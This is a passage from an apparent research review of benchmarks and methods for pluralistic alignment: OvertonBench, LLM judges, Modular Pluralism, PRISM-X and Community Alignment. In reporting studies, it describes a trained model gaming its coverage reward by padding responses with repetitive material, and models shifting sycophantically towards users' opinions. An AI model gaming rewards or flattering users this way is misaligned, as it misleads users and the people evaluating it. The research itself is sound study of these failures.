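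The weighted score largely avoids this problem, but it adds little credit for representing small groups. On gun control, a response that satisfied only the largest group would score 0.61 and leave nearly four people in ten unrepresented. A study of broad input should report both scores, since a model could improve on one and get worse on the other.

### What the eight models scored

The table gives scores adjusted for the difficulty of each question, except in the last two columns, which give the unadjusted score for each set of questions.

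| Model | Plain, all questions | Weighted, all questions | Plain, political questions | Plain, PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
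| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarise the plain scores as 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. Only Gemma's plain score differed from the average by a statistically significant amount, and with eight models tested, one such result could easily occur by chance.

A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have a plain score of 0.169, and all eight models scored clearly higher. The researchers also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it. This raised the score to 0.687, so the models together still missed almost a third of the viewpoints. The pooled figure probably overstates what a single response could achieve, because pooling gives a group with one member eight chances to award a 4. A response that merged all eight texts might also leave people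 feeling less represented than the one text that suited them best.

A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, and the margin was small. The researchers suggest that people in a large group disagree more about whether a response represents them, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. If so, some of the shortfall comes from the cut-off rather than the models.

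The rankings also depend heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the PRISM questions. DeepSeek V3 leads overall partly because three quarters of the questions came from PRISM. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would lead and DeepSeek V3 would drop to fourth. o4-mini also ranked first in an earlier version of the study, in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues surveyed 100 people on 30 questions.

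This makes it risky to draw a general conclusion from one set of questions. A broad-input model might cover more views about family life and fewer about immigration than its narrow-input counterpart, and the overall score would then depend on how many questions of each kind the researchers happened to include. (Anyone who trains on PRISM must also check that the model hasn't already seen the test questions.)

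### Neutrality and coverage

Developers often try to make their models politically neutral, but models that seemed more neutral tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found this by comparing their scores with Model Slant, in which people read two responses to a political question and judged which way they leaned.

With only seven models and 15 questions, the comparison can't establish much. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.41 among seven models runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, which is consistent with anything from a strong trade-off to a moderate relationship in the opposite direction. The reported rank correlation implies that the more neutral model had lower coverage in 13 of the 21 pairs and higher coverage in the other eight. One model, o4-mini, may account for much of the pattern, because it had by far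 the highest coverage on these questions and ranked second most slanted in Model Slant.

The difference between the two ideas is more convincing than the correlation. A bland, centrist response can seem neutral without expressing anyone's position. The researchers also suggest that a response with several distinct views might seem biased next to a blander one. However, their detailed results suggest another explanation, that a response can earn coverage by taking a side. On carbon emissions, o4-mini expressed only the majority's support for regulation. It covered one of the four viewpoints, held by 80% of participants, while GPT-4.1, Claude and DeepSeek V3 covered none.

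This could distort a comparison in the example of the town that disagrees about school phones. Suppose residents give a 5 to a response that argues for their position, a 1 to one that argues against it and a 3 to a fair summary of all three positions. The model that always recommends a ban would score 0.33 on plain coverage and 0.50 on weighted coverage, while the model that always lists all three answers would score zero on both. People may not rate this way, but they could, because "represented" in the question could mean either that a response includes their view or that it favours it.

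The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a question that would help, which asks people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that other views may also appear in it. It defines the most neutral answer as the one with the highest level of approval that all sides can reach at once. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, and 60% of each side approve of a second, the second is more neutral. Neutrality in this sense is close to coverage, so whether the two trade off depends partly on how researchers define neutrality.

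### An LLM judge in place of participants

Surveying a thousand people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. For each prediction, they gave the model a participant's written statement and that person's ratings of the other seven responses to the same question. They tested only the political questions.

The predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other seven ratings, without looking at the new response, gave an error of 0.70. Most of the judge's accuracy therefore seems to come from information about the person rather than from reading the response. This is a serious weakness when comparing two models, because the same people rate both and only the responses differ.

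The main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores. To calculate it, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven, ranked all eight again, and repeated this for each model in turn. This is a reasonable test of adding one new model to an existing human ranking, but ranking models without any human ratings is much harder. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose predicted coverage was 0.329, compared with 0.226 from human ratings. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

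An overestimate of 0.10 is large relative to the gap of 0.14 between the best and worst models on these questions. If the judge makes the same error for both models in a comparison, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The table shows how well this worked for four pairs of models. A negative figure means the judge scored the other model higher.

| Comparison | Lead in human scores | Lead in judge's scores |
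|---|---|---|
| o4-mini over GPT-4.1 | 0.090 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek R1 over DeepSeek V3 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 over Llama 4 Maverick | 0.028 | −0.028 |
| GPT-4.1 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.042 | −0.132 |

DeepSeek's two models share a base model, which makes them the most similar pair here, but the judge still missed more than half of the gap between them. A broad-input model and its narrow-input counterpart would probably be more alike than any of these pairs, so the judge's errors on the two should cancel more fully. But the true gap would probably be smaller too, and changing the raters could alter the features that mislead the judge. Huang and colleagues, for example, believed that their public constitution made a model refuse more often. The safest check would be to collect human ratings of both models on some of the questions and see whether the judge gets the gap right, which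 is more informative than whether it agrees with people on each model separately.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to shortlist models before a human study, which seems sensible if the shortlist is generous. They also used it to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. Gemini 3 Pro's low score suggests that the judge doesn't automatically favour its own developer's models. The gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is well within the judge's known errors.

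Judges also struggle with the structure of arguments. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines debates from the website Kialo with Reddit discussions to test how well models tell viewpoints apart. It reports that models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misclassify passages where a writer concedes a point to the other side. A judge that makes these errors could read "a ban would reduce distraction, but pupils need their phones" as two opinions and credit the response with covering both.

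### Validity

Wu and Bodhwani argue that coverage needs a second measure alongside it, because a model can raise its coverage by producing more views, including views that nobody holds. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set that a response contains, then

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Validity is the share of a response's views that people hold. Suppose one response about school phones describes the full ban and allowing phones at breaks. It covers two of the town's three views, and residents support both, so its coverage is 0.67 and its validity is 1. A second response lists eight policies, including all three that residents support and five that none of them do, such as compulsory phone use in every lesson. Its coverage is 1, but its validity is 3/8 (about 0.38). Judged by coverage alone, the second response is better, but it would give readers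 a worse idea of what the town thinks.

OvertonBench has no measure of validity. Participants judge only whether a response represents their own view, so additional views lower the score only if they make people feel less well represented. Longer responses have more room for extra views, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging to future work. A broad-input model might therefore score higher just by writing longer lists of views.

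Validity is hard to measure because it requires a nearly complete list of the views people hold. If 1% of Americans hold an opinion, there is about a 55% chance that nobody in a sample of 60 does, and a model that mentioned it would then lose validity for describing a real view. Researchers would need to use larger samples, or show people the model's additional views and ask whether anyone could reasonably hold them. They would also need to merge paraphrases, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, or a model could improve its validity by repeating one popular view in different words.

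### False balance

Checking validity would reveal a view with no supporters, but not false balance when a fringe view has a few supporters and little evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not discuss false balance by name, though several of their choices reduce the risk.

OvertonBench adopts Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, but its clustering doesn't apply that definition. The view of every group of participants counts as part of the Overton window, even if the group has only one member, and nobody checks whether the view is reasonable.

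The choice of questions is a better safeguard. Poole-Dayan and colleagues limit the benchmark to subjective questions with no single correct answer, which excludes subjects like vaccine safety, where people disagree with well-established facts. But the boundary isn't always clear. The PRISM questions include whether aliens exist, whether social media harms young people and which conspiracy theory is likely to be true, and evidence bears on all of these.

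A benchmark that excludes every factual question as settled would also fail to test whether models acknowledge that some facts are disputed. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database. Whether each claim is true depends on whose authority one accepts. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes.

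The weighted score limits how much a model gains from covering fringe views. On the Russia question, four viewpoints with one supporter each made up half of the plain score but only 7% of the weighted score. But neither score penalises a response for giving a fringe view as much space as the majority's. They may even discourage models from saying accurately how much support a view has. Someone with an unusual opinion could feel less represented by a response that describes it as unusual, and if they rated the response 3 instead of 4, the model would get no credit for covering that viewpoint.

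Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would deal with more of the problem. Researchers would put the same question to several well-sampled groups, collect views from each, and ask every group which of the views are relevant or defensible. They would record disagreement about what counts as reasonable rather than settle it themselves. They could calculate coverage and validity separately for each group. Also rating whether a response accurately describes how much support each view has would address false balance most directly.

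### When the user reveals an opinion

OvertonBench asks a model each question without giving it any information about the user. In real conversations, people often reveal what they think, and models tend to agree with them, which is called sycophancy. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called PLURALEVAL to test how this affects coverage.

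The researchers collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes, split the comments into individual opinions, and grouped these into distinct viewpoints. They then asked models for several plausible opinions on the same subject, and an LLM judge checked which of the viewpoints each list covered. When the prompt revealed the user's belief, the lists covered fewer viewpoints and left out opposing ones in particular. The models also became worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one test, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time when the prompt expressed a belief.

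Coverage fell even though the models had been asked for a range of opinions. The effect could be larger for ordinary questions, which don't ask for a range, though Mundada and colleagues didn't test this. Reddit users are an unrepresentative reference population, but that matters less here than in a study of whose views a model covers, because both prompts share the same reference set.

The judge's errors are a bigger concern. In replies to peer reviewers, Mundada and colleagues report that the judge agreed with people on 80% of 100 pairs, and that most of its mistakes were lenient, counting an opinion as covered when the response only mentioned something similar. They argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because the judge is lenient with all of them. That holds only if leniency helps every model equally, and a lenient judge has more to accept from a model that writes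 vaguely about many subjects than from one that states a few positions precisely. A reviewer also noted that they had not shown that higher scores match people's own sense of which responses are more pluralistic. OvertonBench does more to establish that match by asking people directly.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that measuring coverage misses the main failure. A model that agrees with every user will express many views across its conversations, so it can look pluralistic overall while each user hears only their own opinion. They propose scoring whether a model keeps disagreement visible and changes its position only for good reasons, such as new evidence, rather than because the user insists. In a small test with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o, both models shifted towards users' opinions and scored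 poorly on this measure.

Their objection applies more to measures that pool many responses than to OvertonBench, which scores one response at a time. OvertonBench still has a gap, because a model could cover most views when asked neutrally and drop them as soon as the user takes a side. People may also dispute which changes of position are "principled", as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge. It would be simpler to ask each OvertonBench question twice, with and without a stated opinion, and compare the coverage.

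A wider rater pool may do little to reduce sycophancy. If raters of every kind reward a model for agreeing with them, as the participants in *PRISM-X* did, a more varied pool will teach the model to agree with a wider range of people. The model's coverage would still fall whenever a user revealed an opinion.

### Training a model for coverage

Some researchers now train models for Overton pluralism directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) started with a dataset of social situations, with perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. They first taught small models to list perspectives and then summarise them. In the next stage, each model wrote several responses to a prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

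The reward had three parts. Coverage, worth up to 1.5 points, depended on the share of the dataset's perspectives that the response matched, as measured by a sentence-similarity model. Each perspective the response listed could match only one in the dataset, so a vague sentence couldn't earn credit several times. Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3 points, depended on the share of listed perspectives that differed from one another. Correct formatting was worth up to 0.2 points.

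The table compares two of the trained models with the same models before this training, explicitly told to offer several perspectives. The first test is the researchers' own and automatically checks whether one text implies another (entailment). The second is an adjusted version of OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Entailment score: instructed → trained | OvertonBench score: instructed → trained |
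|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 → 45.6 | 0.394 → 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 → 47.2 | 0.337 → 0.428 |

The Llama model's entailment score more than doubled, but its OvertonBench score rose by only 8%. Some of the entailment gain must come from learning the kinds of perspectives in the training data, which a language model wrote. The OvertonBench gains are more relevant but less certain, because no participants rated the new responses. Both increases (0.03 and 0.09) are smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's error on Claude, and a judge may credit a uniform list of labelled perspectives more readily than ordinary prose.

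Fu and colleagues also found that a model exploited the measure when they removed the uniqueness reward. Its responses kept getting longer during training as it inflated its coverage with repetitive material, and restoring the reward stopped the growth. However, none of the three parts rewards validity. A perspective that nobody holds doesn't reduce coverage, and it doesn't reduce uniqueness as long as it differs from the others in the list. The second school-phone response, with its five unsupported policies, would get full scores for coverage and uniqueness.

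These results make it harder to claim that broad input improved a model's coverage, because coverage can rise without a broad rater pool. Raising it may not even require training. When Fu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to give several perspectives, it scored 0.441 on the same version of OvertonBench, more than any of the trained models. A narrow-input model given that instruction is therefore a demanding baseline for a broad-input model, and it needs no further training.

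## Steering a model to a named viewpoint: Modular Pluralism and PRISM-X

Steerable pluralism, in which a model reflects a particular view on request, looks like the easiest of the three definitions to test, because researchers can change the requested view and see whether the answer changes. It is harder to show that the new answer accurately represents the view, and harder still to show that the people who rated the model's responses influenced it.

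### Consulting models trained on different communities

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried to get more viewpoints out of a finished model without retraining it. They trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, each on text from a different community. The standard set has six of these community models, based on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. A main model uses their output when it receives a question. The broad public input is therefore text that communities write rather than their members' ratings of responses.

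The procedure depends on the kind of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, all six community models comment on the question, and the main model summarises their comments in one response. For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on it. For distributional pluralism, the main model calculates its answer probabilities six times, once with each comment in its prompt. The system then averages the six results, weighting each community by, for example, its share of the population.

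Feng and colleagues compared this system with three baselines: the main model alone, the main model prompted to reflect diverse values and perspectives, and a "mixture of experts", in which the main model uses only the output of the community model that best suits the question. They ran two tests for each kind of pluralism.

Both Overton tests used situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values relevant to each situation. In the textual entailment test, a separate language model checked whether any sentence in a response implied each listed value, and the score was the percentage of values implied. Modular Pluralism beat the strongest baseline by a relative 27.8% with Llama 2 13B as the main model and 50.3% with ChatGPT. Its responses still covered only about 15% of the values with Llama 2 13B and 29% with ChatGPT.

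In the other Overton test, five people and GPT-4 each chose which of two responses better reflected pluralistic values. Modular Pluralism won more often than the strongest baseline, by 16.5% in one version and 45.8% in the other. (The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to the human judges.)

The table shows three of the other four tests. In the Value Kaleidoscope steering test, the model had to classify a given value as supporting an action, opposing it or able to do either. In the OpinionQA test, it had to select a group's most common survey answer. The GlobalOpinionQA figures are average Jensen-Shannon distances from countries' survey answers, so lower is better. All the main models had been through alignment training.

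| Test | Main model | Alone | With instruction | One community model | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 27.9% | 35.0% | 52.2% |
| | ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| OpinionQA, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 45.6% | 40.3% | 50.8% |
| | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, distance | Llama 2 13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.352 | 0.286 |
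| | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

In the sixth test, MoralChoice, models chose between two actions. The target was certainty in clear cases and an even split in ambiguous ones. Modular Pluralism reduced the distance from this target by 16.1% on average, but the researchers assumed the even split rather than measuring what people think.

The method did best in every row of the table, but some of the gains may have little to do with viewpoints. Llama 2's 21.0% is well below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so the model probably had trouble with the task itself. ChatGPT had less to gain, scoring 84.0% alone and 85.5% with Modular Pluralism when the "either" cases were left out.

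### Health questions and the effect of length

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, tested the same method on health. Their dataset has about 13,600 situations that involve conflicting values, such as refusing a vaccine, and over 5,000 multiple-choice questions. For all eight aligned models, instructing the model to be pluralistic gave higher Overton coverage than Modular Pluralism did. Seven of the eight also had higher coverage with no instruction than with Modular Pluralism. The table gives coverage for three of the models, with the average number of sentences per response in brackets.

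| Main model | Alone | With instruction | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% (9.2) | 32.2% (11.6) | 18.1% (5.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% (13.6) | 33.0% (15.3) | 14.8% (6.7) |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% (16.8) | 40.6% (17.9) | 22.2% (9.0) |

The coverage scores are hard to interpret because the responses differ in length. An entailment model checks sentences one at a time, so every extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Modular Pluralism's summaries were short and sometimes packed several arguments into one sentence, which can also lower the score. If we divide coverage by the number of sentences, Modular Pluralism does at least as well as the instruction with all three models. This correction is crude because the first few sentences of a response probably cover the most obvious values, but it suggests that length explains much of the gap.

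Pairwise judgments offer a partial check. Shetty and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare responses to 100 situations, and Modular Pluralism had no clear advantage over any baseline. The instruction did best against Modular Pluralism. Modular Pluralism did better with the human judges than with GPT-4, so GPT-4 may also rate longer responses higher, as the entailment model does. Researchers who use either kind of score should at least report response lengths, and preferably compare responses of similar length.

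The method's community models learned from political news and social media, which may contain few of the values that matter in a decision about dialysis or organ donation. The main model also seems to leave out many of the values the community models do provide, which limits how much their variety helps users. The community models' comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values in VITAL, while the final responses covered between 15% and 25%. Six comments contain more sentences than one summary, so the real loss is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

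Training the community models may not have been necessary either. Shetty and colleagues replaced them with copies of Mistral 7B that had no additional training, each told to play a different health-related role. The comments covered 44.2% of the values with six roles and 49.4% with ten. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a system that generates six suitable personas for each situation. On Modular Pluralism's own test cases, with Llama 2 13B as the main model, it raised coverage from 22.2% to 30.0% and steering accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7%. It also used newer models to write the personas and comments, so the comparison isn't purely between training and prompting. The simple instruction in VITAL still gave higher coverage than this system with four of the seven models that both studies tested.

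### Closer to the group, or a caricature of it

The OpinionQA steering test checks only whether the model picks a group's most common answer. If 70% of a group opposes a ban on school phones, a model that gives the whole group that opinion gets full marks. Wu and Bodhwani propose a fidelity test that uses the group's full range of answers. Let H be the distribution of the group's real answers, P₀ the model's answers without steering, and P₁ its answers when told to represent the group. For a chosen measure of distance D, the score is

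Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

A positive score means that steering brought the model closer to the group. If the answers changed but came no closer, the score is zero or negative. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of whose opinions reward models favour, for example, found almost no statistically significant effects from steering these models with descriptions of demographic groups. Most of the models matched the groups better without the descriptions.

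Steering can earn a positive score even when it exaggerates a group's majority view. Suppose 30% of a group supports the phone ban and the rest oppose it. The unsteered model puts support at 60%, and the steered model puts it at 10%. Total variation falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the score is 0.1 and steering appears to have worked. But the model now caricatures the group by shrinking its minority from 30% to 10%. A steered model that put support at 50% would also score 0.1, although it errs in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore need to report how far the steered answers still are from the group's, and in which direction.

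Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured this kind of exaggeration across countries. They had four open models answer a values survey and a personality test as people from different countries, then calculated how far each country's answers were from the average across all countries. They divided this distance by the same figure for real people, so 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones.

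When the prompt gave only the country, the models produced between 184% and 501% of the real divergence between countries. Divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference, so 400% means differences about twice their real size. When the prompt described each respondent's personality, beliefs and lifestyle in detail, the models produced only 14% to 59%, making the countries too alike. The detailed descriptions had the best Jensen-Shannon scores in six of eight comparisons but flattened the differences most in all eight. Part of this flattening probably came from the method, because the researchers drew the personal details from the same list for every country.

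Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the instruction to see whether the result holds, and including questions on which the group hardly differs from other people. The instruction should barely change a faithful model's answers to those questions, so a large change suggests that the model is relying on stereotypes.

High fidelity isn't always desirable. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared five models' decisions on German credit applications with historical decisions that gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and status as foreign workers. The models initially relied on these characteristics less than the historical decisions did, and resisted adopting the historical weights when given them. Matching the historical decisions more closely could have meant more discrimination.

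### How post-training affects steering

Users can also steer a model by giving it examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a task description and a series of examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and tested how well the models predicted the next answer. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. In two of those seven, the task was to predict which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what tuned models learn in training.

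Tuning didn't make the models worse at using examples in general. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it improved accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in two. The researchers suggest that tuned models may favor certain answers so strongly that a few examples of someone's opinions cannot change them. This would make it harder for users with unusual views to get a model to reflect those views.

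Their remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, further trains a base model on tasks with varied answers, many of them recorded from individual people. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks and held some out for testing. The model reads a description and predicts a series of answers, using the earlier ones as evidence for the later ones. The description doesn't determine which answer comes first, so the model predicts best when its probabilities match the distribution of answers. On unseen tasks, the tuned models mostly did as well as the base models at steering from examples. They matched target distributions significantly better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one.

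One of the study's smaller experiments is relevant to whether the training data made the difference. The researchers trained some models on about 3,900 examples of varied answers and others on the same amount of data about knowledge and ability. The models trained on varied answers had a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions (0.086 against 0.111), but steering hardly changed. The varied data also included poems and random numbers, so the result is more about variety in the data than variety in the people who supplied it.

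### Personalised training with real people

Most studies of personalisation use simulated users, but for *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated responses for PRISM two years earlier. Each participant had four conversations, talking to four unnamed models at once in each. Three followed the original PRISM instructions, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing.

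All the models were versions of Llama 3.1. The base model was Meta's ordinary 8-billion-parameter assistant. The pooled model was trained further with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personalised model was trained similarly but also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which went in front of that person's prompts. The prompted model had no extra training and received a written description of the participant, either their demographics alone or a fuller profile that GPT-4o wrote from their PRISM data. Half of the participants got an 8-billion-parameter version of the prompted model, and half got a 70-billion-parameter version.

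For each model, the table shows how often participants preferred its first response, how its ratings for whole conversations compared with the base model's on a 100-point scale, and the average length of its first response.

| Model | First response preferred | Rating relative to base | Characters in first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
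| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

About three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings also appeared in the pooled model, which wasn't tailored to the individual user. The remaining 1.5 points are statistically significant but small. The pooled model did well even though Kirk and colleagues had reason to expect that combining ratings from people who want contradictory things would produce a model that suited nobody very well. They suggest that people share enough preferences for most of them to benefit. However, the pool included the participants' own earlier ratings, so the pooled model may have adapted to the kinds of questions they ask.

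Length explains part of the result. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The two models with extra training were also more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants favoured both traits.

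The pooled model was trained on broad input, but the study doesn't show that breadth helped it. The model it was compared with had no additional preference training, and none of the four had extra training on a narrow group's ratings. People might have liked a model trained on ratings from 500 Londoners just as much. The study also asked participants about their preferences and whether a model seemed personalised, not whether a response represented their view.

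The weak result for written descriptions is a reason to be cautious about steering by demographic label, although Kirk and colleagues note that larger models and better prompts would probably do better. Age, gender and job are weak predictors of what a person wants from a conversation.

### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and written statements about their values. This was also a demanding test of steering, because the researchers knew how the real person had responded. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models based on transcripts of the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations and then ranked the models.

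| | Agrees with participant's top choice |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, participant's transcripts | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row shows how often participants ranked first the model they had rated highest, and even they weren't fully consistent. The simulated users reproduced the broad order of the models, with both trained models ahead of the base model and the prompted model last. But the version that read real transcripts wrongly put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, even though its overall scores correlated with the human ones at 0.99. The order of those two models was the most important result for personalisation.

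The simulated users' rankings also depended heavily on each model's position. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best 7% of the time, while real people only slightly preferred the last position.

Simulated users tended to choose familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. The groups of conversations about abortion, UK immigration and Israel-Palestine included only ones started by real people. A study that relied on simulated users could therefore miss the subjects on which a broader rater pool might matter most.

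### Whether steering needs broad input

Steerability may mostly reflect a general ability to follow instructions. A model can learn the usual arguments for and against a phone ban from its original training text, and almost any group of raters can teach it to present them on request. Several results fit this explanation. ChatGPT did nearly as well alone as with six community models on the easier steering test, and untrained role-players covered almost as many health values as trained ones. In Weller and Barkett's study of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights, giving GPT-5.4-nano a description of how the court had weighed different factors, without retraining it, raised its similarity to the court's weighting from −0.21 to 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1.

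High steerability can be a fault. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights, and interpreted large changes in a model's answers as susceptibility to manipulation. A narrow-input model that agrees with whatever a prompt suggests could therefore score well on steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* complicates this explanation because it found that tuned models lost some of their ability to adapt to people's examples but kept their general abilities. Tests that steer with examples may therefore reveal more about training than tests that only name a group.

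Steering tests also leave out the model's default behaviour, which is what people get when they simply ask a question. A worse default can even raise the fidelity score. In the earlier example, the group splits 30 to 70. Suppose a broad-input model and a narrow-input model both split 25 to 75 when steered, but by default the broad-input model splits 40 to 60 and the narrow-input model 60 to 40. Steering moves the broad-input model 0.05 closer to the group and the narrow-input model 0.25 closer, so the narrow-input model gets a score five times as high because it started further away.

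Even so, there is a good case for steerability, because access to many views on request is itself a form of representation. A parent who opposes any rule on phones and wants to write to the school is better served by a model that can produce a strong argument for that view than by one that mentions it briefly in every summary. No single default can do this for everyone. People also seem to like controlling how a model adapts to them. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 on average when it used preferences they stated or ratings they gave, and at 53 when it inferred their preferences from other data.

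The defence is weaker when people ask for advice, because they may not know which other views to request. An interface could help by presenting several distinct voices that users can question, as *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, suggests. But then the default would include several views, so researchers should test it for Overton pluralism as well.

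Steering also has to work equally well for different groups, and broader input could plausibly help with this. Modular Pluralism's standard community models, trained largely on American text, reduced the distance between the model's answers and survey answers by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. When Feng and colleagues added a community model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the distance for Nigeria and Kenya fell by a further 6.7% on average, while results for unrelated countries changed little. Steering tests are therefore most likely to show a benefit from broad input for groups whose views rarely appear in a model's original training text.

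## Community Alignment: when the answers offered are too alike

Raters can only choose among the responses they see. If a parent in the school-phone town wants no rule and all four candidate responses recommend a ban, the parent still has to pick one, and may pick the friendliest or the shortest. The training data then record a preference about tone or length, but not the parent's view on phones. Recruiting more parents who want no rule wouldn't help, because they would have the same four choices.

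Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this is a general problem, because different models tend to give similar answers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, compared what people prefer with what models write and tested how much the similarity matters in training. They also released Community Alignment, a dataset they designed to avoid the problem.

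*Value Drifts* (2025) finds a similar lack of variety in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected responses took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. The paper suggests that this is why preference training on such data barely changes the values a model expresses. The similarity between responses may also help explain why preference training had so little effect on the spread of answers in Ziaei's study.

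### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses. Zhang and colleagues had selected three of the responses by hand, two leaning towards opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

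For 70% of the prompts, the values came from two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. A response scored 0 if it expressed traditional or survival values, 1 if it expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and 0.5 if it was balanced. A person's score on each scale was the average score of the responses they chose.

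In all five countries, scores on both scales centred on the middle, but many people leaned each way. People differed more within countries than between them, so recruiting raters from more countries may add less variety than expected, at least for everyday prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The paper's headline finding is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This is the share of people who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores, not how often people liked the models' answers.

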